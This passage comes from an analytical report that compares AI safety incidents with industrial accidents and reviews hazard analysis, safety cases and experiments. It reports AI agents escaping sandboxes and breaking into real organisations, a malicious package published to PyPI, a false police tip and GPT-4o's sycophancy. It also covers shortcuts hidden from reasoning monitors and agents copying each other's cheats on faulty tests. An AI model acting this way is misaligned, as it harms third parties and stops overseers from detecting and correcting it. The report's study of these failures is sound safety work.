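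The comparison is weaker on misleading figures. A BP executive said improving injury rates had persuaded senior managers not to intervene at the refinery. There is no comparable evidence that a good score or a low incident count persuaded anyone at OpenAI to continue. A high score on ExploitGym means a model is better at hacking, which should have made staff more cautious. The incident therefore supports the claim that a test score can miss a systemic weakness, but not the claim that good scores stop people from looking for one.

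OpenAI's staff also had less time and experience to draw on than the refinery's owners, who had known for years that a flare was safer than the blowdown drum. The intrusion began 46 days after the sighting on 26 May, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind. This is at most a partial excuse, because although cooperation among hundreds of agents was new, a program reaching the internet from a sandbox is a familiar security problem.

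Repairs may also last for less time when the hazard is a capable agent, because an agent can search for another way out, unlike the liquid in a distillation tower after engineers fix a faulty alarm. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within two days of the rebuild, so the absence of further trouble on 7 July was very weak evidence that the repair had worked.

Hindsight makes the warnings at OpenAI look clearer than they may have been at the time. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alert of 27 June stood out or was one of hundreds. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, could compare the fatal start-up at Texas City with 19 earlier ones. The board also interviewed workers and managers and published its own account of their decisions, whereas most of the evidence about decisions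 at OpenAI comes from the company itself and from employees who spoke to journalists.

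## In which other AI cases did good numbers sit beside a systemic weakness?

Good numbers may have played a larger part in some other AI cases than they did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. For each case, it helps to ask what the numbers were, what the weakness was, who knew about it and whether better counting would have revealed it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

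OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the model's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked fine. The company had also run A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

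OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Leveson's argument leads us to expect this kind of problem, in which parts that pass their own tests produce a bad result together.

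OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, training would have made the model more flattering, and the change would have looked like an improvement in the tests. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same flaw would have affected both the training and the tests meant to check it.

Before each launch, experienced staff spend time talking to the model, and this time a few said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched despite the testers' unease because its numbers were good and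 users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now says was "the wrong call".

This is the best evidence from AI for the claim that good numbers lead people to set warnings aside, since OpenAI gives the good numbers as its reason for doing so. The evidence is limited because the warning was vague. GPT-4o had also received five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

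Testers could probably have caught the flattery with a better count. They could ask the same question twice, with the user favouring a different answer each time, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that staff concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The second change matters more for problems nobody has thought to measure yet.

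### Claude's break-ins at real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, similar to the tasks in ExploitGym. They had been told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. In fact, the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

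In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

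Before the search, Anthropic had counted no such incidents, and the two victims it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Even after the search, the count looked low, since the incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. But this rate is little help in predicting what the models would do in other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks, the models and the threshold for counting an action all differed.

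The first count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found test runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan had flagged for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious.

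The architectural weakness was that very few safeguards separated the models from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had been strengthening its monitoring of agents used internally, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Staff watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

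Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so nobody ignored a warning about it, but there were signs in the records. Early in the PyPI run, the model's written reasoning included a statement that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. Someone reading the log at the time could have stopped the test.

A quick check before each test could have revealed the open connection, though counting harmful answers would not have. Staff would only have needed to see whether the environment could reach an outside address. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify this before every evaluation.

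In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

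Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope. The case involved both a missing test and an architectural weakness. Isolation would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models' tendencies. A better test might have led someone to check the isolation.

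A second safeguard could have failed for the same reason as the first. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, but these missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught it.

That spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. In April it responded by freezing changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, although it has not found a single root cause.

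### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model posed as a possible witness and submitted a tip.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives. Officials did not explain why, so it may have been luck that detectives never saw it.

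Anthropic gave the model access to live websites and instructed it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, a common way to affect the outside world, and no other safeguard stopped the submission.

The delay had a separate cause. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic began its review with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later expanded the review to tests where it had allowed access, and looked for less serious cases only after searching for severe ones. That order was sensible for a search that began after an emergency, but a company that routinely checked what its agents submitted to other people's websites would not have had to wait for the search.

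No good score seems to have hidden this problem. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 for extreme behaviour, such as blackmail and framing someone for a crime, but chose not to publish the full results. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that "we do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This counts against the idea that developers take their own scores at face value.

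A log of every form an agent submitted to an outside website would have caught the tip, and so would a rule that held each form for approval. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the police tip with other cases, such as models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around fees or access tokens to reach data. The company judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

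Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works. When the company tested the new tool on the cases in the report, it blocked all of them. This is weaker evidence that the tool would block other kinds of action, because Anthropic already knew about these cases.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training error. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as technically satisfying a task's instructions without doing the work. It accidentally also penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, which developers monitor for misconduct.

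Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so a developer who counted only these would have reported a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had made the shortcuts harder to see, much as a bonus for low injury rates can discourage workers from reporting injuries.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had shown in 2025 that this could happen. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they deliberately penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it learned to cheat without revealing that intention. Although the general danger was known, Google's training system did not prevent it in this run. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

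Anthropic reported in August that it had made the same kind of error. A fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which the company traced to several misconfigurations. It has since added technical measures to make such accidents less likely. Two leading developers have now made a mistake that both were trying to avoid, which suggests that their training systems had become hard to control. Anthropic blamed some of its problems on messy code that had accumulated over time.

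A better count did reveal Google's problem. It compared what the model did with what it wrote, and so found hidden shortcuts that reading the reasoning alone would have missed. Developers can therefore replace the poor measure with a better one, at least where they can tell that a shortcut occurred.

### Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars have a longer record of public investigations. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

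The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The company had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. This left the human operator as the main safeguard, and she was looking at her phone.

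The investigators traced these problems to the company. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and its self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The board concluded that Uber had an inadequate safety culture.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Someone who counted only crashes that looked like Uber's fault might have found this reassuring. But other numbers were bad. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that killed Herzberg that Uber was struggling in Arizona to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions by a human driver. The Information later revealed that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had emailed executives days before Herzberg's death to warn that the cars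 were having too many accidents and that operators were not properly trained or supervised. As at Texas City, safeguards decayed and warnings went unheeded, but at Uber a good number was not the main reason these problems stayed hidden.

In September 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, announced that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers during their first million driverless miles, and in 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres.

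The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and its parent companies and published its report in January 2024. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff tried to show the officials a video but had connection problems, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

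The crash figures may have been accurate, but they could not have revealed either weakness, because they counted collisions and did not record what the car did afterwards or how honestly the company dealt with regulators. A million miles is also too few to show much about rare accidents. An investigator could have found the software problem by asking what the car would do with a person underneath it, but would have had to look at how staff had handled earlier incidents to find the organisational one. There is no good evidence, however, for the most important part of the comparison with BP, which is that the figures made Cruise's managers careless.

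### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has a much longer record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported this figure in November, soon after California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets.

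The crash figure deserves more weight than a refinery's injury rate because it measures the harm people most want driverless cars to avoid, over enough miles to give a meaningful rate. It is weaker evidence about the rarest outcomes, such as deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

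An average can also hide a weakness in one setting. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so even a serious problem with closed freeways would barely change a figure based mostly on city driving. Counting each time a car entered a closed road would show such a problem before anyone was hurt. The pauses suggest that Waymo and the state treated the events as precursors to harm, despite the good crash record. The public evidence does not show whether an organisational weakness contributed to the events.

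### Which cases fit the industrial pattern?

At Texas City, managers took reassurance from a good number while safeguards decayed and people inside the company saw the danger. The table compares the AI cases with that pattern.

| Case | Good number that reassured people? | Who knew of a problem beforehand? | Would a better count have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Some testers, vaguely | Yes, a sycophancy test |
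| Claude's break-ins | No evidence | Nobody knew of the open connection | Yes, a check on isolation |
| Police tip | No | No evidence that anyone did | Yes, a log of submitted forms |
| Google's training error | It could have, but Google checked further | The general danger was known | Yes, and it did |
| Uber | Mixed numbers | At least one manager, in detail | Partly, but bad numbers were available |
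| Cruise | Good numbers, unclear effect | No evidence before the crash | Not for its dealings with regulators |
| Waymo | Good numbers, which did not prevent a pause | Unclear | Yes, for entries into closed roads |

GPT-4o is the closest match, although the harm was less visible than an explosion and OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Uber's case is similar in its organisational failings. Cruise had a favourable record and a serious organisational weakness, but the link between them is missing. Google's error is mainly a measurement problem. The Claude break-ins and the police tip show real architectural weaknesses that nobody was measuring, but no misleading number concealed them.

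Most of the "yes" answers in the last column benefit from hindsight. Choosing the right count from the thousands of things a company could measure is harder before an accident has shown what to look for.

These cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because each became known after something had gone wrong. They also overrepresent companies that publish their mistakes. A fair estimate would need to include launches that went well despite testers' doubts, and test environments with open connections that no model used. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but it counted incidents, so an open connection that no model exploited would not appear in the total. The company's April review of training environments is more useful here, because Anthropic checked for faults whether or not they had caused an accident. It found them in more than one environment in ten.

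## Can hazard analysis and experiments find systemic weaknesses in advance?

In its April review of its training environments, Anthropic looked for faults, including ones that had not caused an accident. Engineers in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries do this through hazard analysis, a structured search for conditions that could lead a system to cause harm. A few researchers have begun to apply it to AI companies. Other researchers build small systems of AI agents, change how the agents are connected and measure the effect.

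### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory of accidents, which treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller is any person, team or program that directs something else. It acts on its "process model", its beliefs about the state of whatever it controls, and it needs feedback to keep those beliefs accurate. According to training slides by Thomas (2013), accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. At Texas City, for instance, the operators thought the tower held little liquid because the control-room display showed a low level.

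An imaginary company is deciding whether to release a new model. The analysts first agree on losses and hazards. The losses might include injuries to the public and the theft of customers' data. One hazard would be that the public can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that nobody outside the company may use the model until its safeguards are adequate.

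Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. In this company, a release committee can order engineers to hold back a model. The committee receives scores from testers, reports from security staff and a launch date from the sales department. The diagram may already show a gap, such as testers who can reach the committee only through the manager responsible for the launch.

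The analysts then check each order a controller can give for four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table lists these for the committee's order to hold back a release.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example | Feedback the committee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The committee approves the release on good scores and never hears that testers are uneasy | Testers' unresolved concerns, sent directly to the committee |
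| Given wrongly | The committee holds back an update that fixes a security flaw, so customers keep using the flawed version | Known faults in the version now in use |
| Given at the wrong time | The committee orders a hold after partner companies have received the model | A current list of who has access, and the launch timetable |
| Ended too soon | The committee lifts the hold when engineers report a repair that nobody has checked | Results of a retest by people who did not make the repair |

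Finally, the analysts work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The committee might end a hold too soon because it mistakes a closed repair ticket for a working repair, or because executives want to meet the launch date. The analysts also consider correct orders that have no effect, as when engineers forget a server that still offers the model. They then turn each scenario into a safety requirement, such as an independent retest before anyone can lift a hold.

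Better feedback would not prevent every unsafe decision. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o even though some testers had said it felt off. In STPA, this would be a separate scenario, in which decision-makers receive a warning but give it too little weight.

### Applications to frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might try to send secret code outside. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that such an agent could be used safely. Mylius found scenarios that their sketch did not cover. In one, security staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down, because research managers want to finish urgent work and the staff lack the authority to overrule them. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails and nobody checks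 that it worked.

The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a careful reviewer might have found these additional problems without STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might also find them. But testing the agent alone could not have revealed that security staff lacked authority.

In a broader analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer. They based this developer on companies' safety policies, system cards and other public documents, and assumed that it used coding agents internally and had monitoring, code review and restricted computing environments.

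One of these methods, which checks written plans for missing responsibilities, produced about 50 findings. The public documents described technical safeguards in some detail but often did not identify who was responsible for decisions about them. For example, they mentioned a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who held it. They named an official who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately, but outsiders cannot verify that from the public documents.

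STPA drew attention to delay. A company may have a working command to stop an agent but issue it too late because the alert sits in a queue or the decision needs several approvals. One developer publicly described a 30-minute delay before monitors reviewed an agent's activity, and a fast agent can do a great deal in that time.

The third method is to look for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the same policies shape how developers use agents, what the agents may do, how strictly people review code and when monitors raise an alert. A busy company might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that rarely reveal a problem and keep the same number of reviewers as agents write more code. Each decision may look reasonable, but together they make a common-cause failure more likely.

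Carlucci and colleagues also point out that reviewers often read an agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. Even a careful reviewer may then look for confirmation that the explanation is right. Over time, agents may also write many of the tests and documents that people use to judge later code, so an agent's mistakes could become part of the standard for that code.

The analysis came out shortly before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and anticipated part of it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a test but let the test continue, and the company later promised clearer rules about who can stop a run. This is modest evidence that hazard analysis can identify an organisational weakness in advance. But the warning was general, and the analysis covered everyday coding work rather than hacking tests and did not predict that agents would use a software-installation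 service as a message board.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied hazard analysis more narrowly in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which gives analysts prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. The paper covers a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves systems with several agents, and AI that modifies itself, to later work. The method therefore needs extending before it can deal fully with hundreds of agents that influence one another.

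Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose turning the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce on an agent's tools and data. A bank could use such a rule to stop its agent from making a payment after reading an outside email, unless an employee approves. The rule would apply no matter how persuasive the email was.

AI tools that help with safety analysis need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and shows that the tool could send out a report before anyone had resolved its errors, or attribute two results to different versions of a model without warning. These faults are in the software around the model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

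### Is STPA better than other methods?

Carlucci and colleagues rejected several older methods before starting their analysis. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each component might fail and what would follow. They argue that both methods can miss harmful interactions between parts that are working correctly. But they did not try either method on the AI company they studied, so their paper cannot show how much the older methods would have missed.

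Results from other industries are mixed. Kim's presentation on subsea equipment describes a trial by Japan's space agency in which STPA found everything fault trees had found, plus design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. But STPA and FMEA gave similar results when researchers applied both to a car's forward collision avoidance system.

STPA also depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. They lacked the data to rank their findings by importance, and a long list of plausible hazards can leave managers unsure where to start. They also could not confirm that any of the hazards existed at a real company.

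Hazard analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for threats to the reliability of an online service. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", presumably because engineers would have fixed the defects it found. The result is encouraging, but it is Google's own estimate and concerns reliability rather than safety.

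### The difficulty of assigning probabilities

Managers often want to know how likely a hazard is as well as how it could arise. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts try to work this out by dividing the path to an accident into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Nuclear engineers use the method to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core and to decide which safeguards to improve.

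In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

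The bands are broad because there is little history to draw on, and nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. A model can also fail in ways its designers never listed. Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative approach to loss of control but decided against it. They found no accepted way to divide the problem into steps and no past catastrophe to learn from, and they thought tests of how models tend to behave were too immature to fill the gap.

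Uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply several estimates. Suppose an attack on a bank's agent succeeds only if four things go wrong in turn, and the assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1% and 10%, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all four go wrong is then between:

0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million, and 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000

The two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so the risk could be negligible or one that a bank handling millions of emails would have to fix. If the assessors also ignore a shared cause, the true figure could lie above the upper limit. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply optimistic figures in this way and then ignore the result because it is so small, even though the figures may assume maintenance standards that nobody meets.

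The exercise can still be useful because it makes assessors write down assumptions that others can dispute. If the number depends mostly on how quickly staff notice a fraudulent payment, the bank knows what to investigate next. The number is most dangerous when senior managers see it without those assumptions.

### Safety cases and how they fail

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as that a company can safely release a model, into narrower claims that evidence can support. Mylius shows how to build one from an STPA. To support the claim that a loss will not happen, the writer argues that the company has controlled each hazard that could cause it. Each of those arguments depends on evidence that the company has dealt with the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

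Some of the claims can be about the organisation. The imaginary company might claim that its release committee will hold back an unsafe model even when this delays a launch. A written policy would be weak evidence, because it shows only that the rule exists. Records of past holds, including any that executives overruled, would be stronger evidence, as would a realistic exercise in which testers raised a serious concern and observers recorded what the committee did.

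*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three ways an assurance argument could fail. Developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

Bloomfield and Rushby use aviation to illustrate the danger of addressing the wrong risks. They say no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, mainly in deciding what those requirements should be. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the hazard of one faulty sensor.

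The second danger is greater in AI than in aviation, because engineers do not understand in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby think red teaming and random testing therefore give very little confidence in a model. They recommend surrounding it with simpler safeguards that engineers can check thoroughly. In 2024 they found no mention of such designs in the company and national safety frameworks they examined, though leading developers have since described more monitoring and isolation.

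Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the more useful claim people want to make, which needs a further argument that the test resembles real use. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar gap at Boeing, which told regulators that a flight-control system was safe for the 737 MAX because it had worked on a military tanker, even though the airliner's version differed in important ways.

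A safety case can also miss hazards when people treat it as paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave for the British government, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete, even though their job was to look for hazards.

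Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work. Mylius similarly concludes from the review that an analysis should concentrate on the hazards of most concern and lead to action. Leveson has made a deeper objection, that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them, so they should try to prove it unsafe.

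Bloomfield and Rushby share this worry about confirmation bias. They want writers to attach specific doubts, called "defeaters", to the claims in a safety case, and either answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also suggest writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if somebody looks hard for doubts. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not checked the work properly.

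### Measuring how cheating spreads between agents

Hazard analysis can show that an interaction might be dangerous but not how often it will cause harm. Experiments can sometimes show how often. Researchers can measure a property that arises from the relationships among parts if they can build the whole system, change one relationship and compare the results.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design, sample size and predictions before running it.

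Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it, whereas a cheating agent would make its code return the wrong answer that the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of four or 16, with a shared record that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. A later experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, about code being accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had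 an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may be due to the problems themselves, since a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid controlled for this by planting cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time, compared with 44% without it. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

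The table shows how some other changes affected agents running on Luna.

| What Vaid changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Had an honest agent warn the team about a cheat with no label | 64% | 21% |
| Had honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated if the cheat in the record was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Detecting cheats did not fully prevent further cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated, possibly because the cheats showed them a method that worked, whatever the label. A company that counted only the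 cheats its reviewer caught would have seen a nearly perfect score while cheating continued to spread.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents gave no warning, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

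Evidence that the habit carries over to new work is mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, though the record was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

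### What experiments reach and what they leave out

Vaid's results show that testing agents one at a time can mislead. A developer who saw only the low cheating rate among agents working alone would not have been prepared for what the same model did after seeing one accepted cheat. The experiments also showed that a single sentence about how the system accepts work was a weakness, which an analyst might easily have overlooked. They point to possible fixes, such as accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

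The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because about 80% of the agents ran on Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also depend heavily on the model, as the large difference between Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 shows.

Some evidence of similar behaviour comes from outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, most agents that had spent several hours on the main message board joined the attack. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board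 only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents inclined to misbehave as well as influencing them, and the incident alone cannot show how much each effect mattered.

The largest omission in Vaid's experiments is the human organisation, since no people took part. Researchers can run thousands of copies of an agent and vary one sentence, but they can't do the same with an AI company to test the effect of a tighter launch schedule. Nor can they find out by experiment what would have happened at Texas City without the budget cuts.

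Companies could still test some of the human parts. To check whether an agent's explanations make reviewers less critical, as Carlucci and colleagues suspect, a company could plant faults in code and hide the explanations from half of the reviewers. It could also send a simulated alert to on-call staff and time their response. These exercises would measure how people behave in one task under known conditions, but would reveal less about what managers do when stopping a test would delay an important product, particularly if everyone knows it is an exercise.

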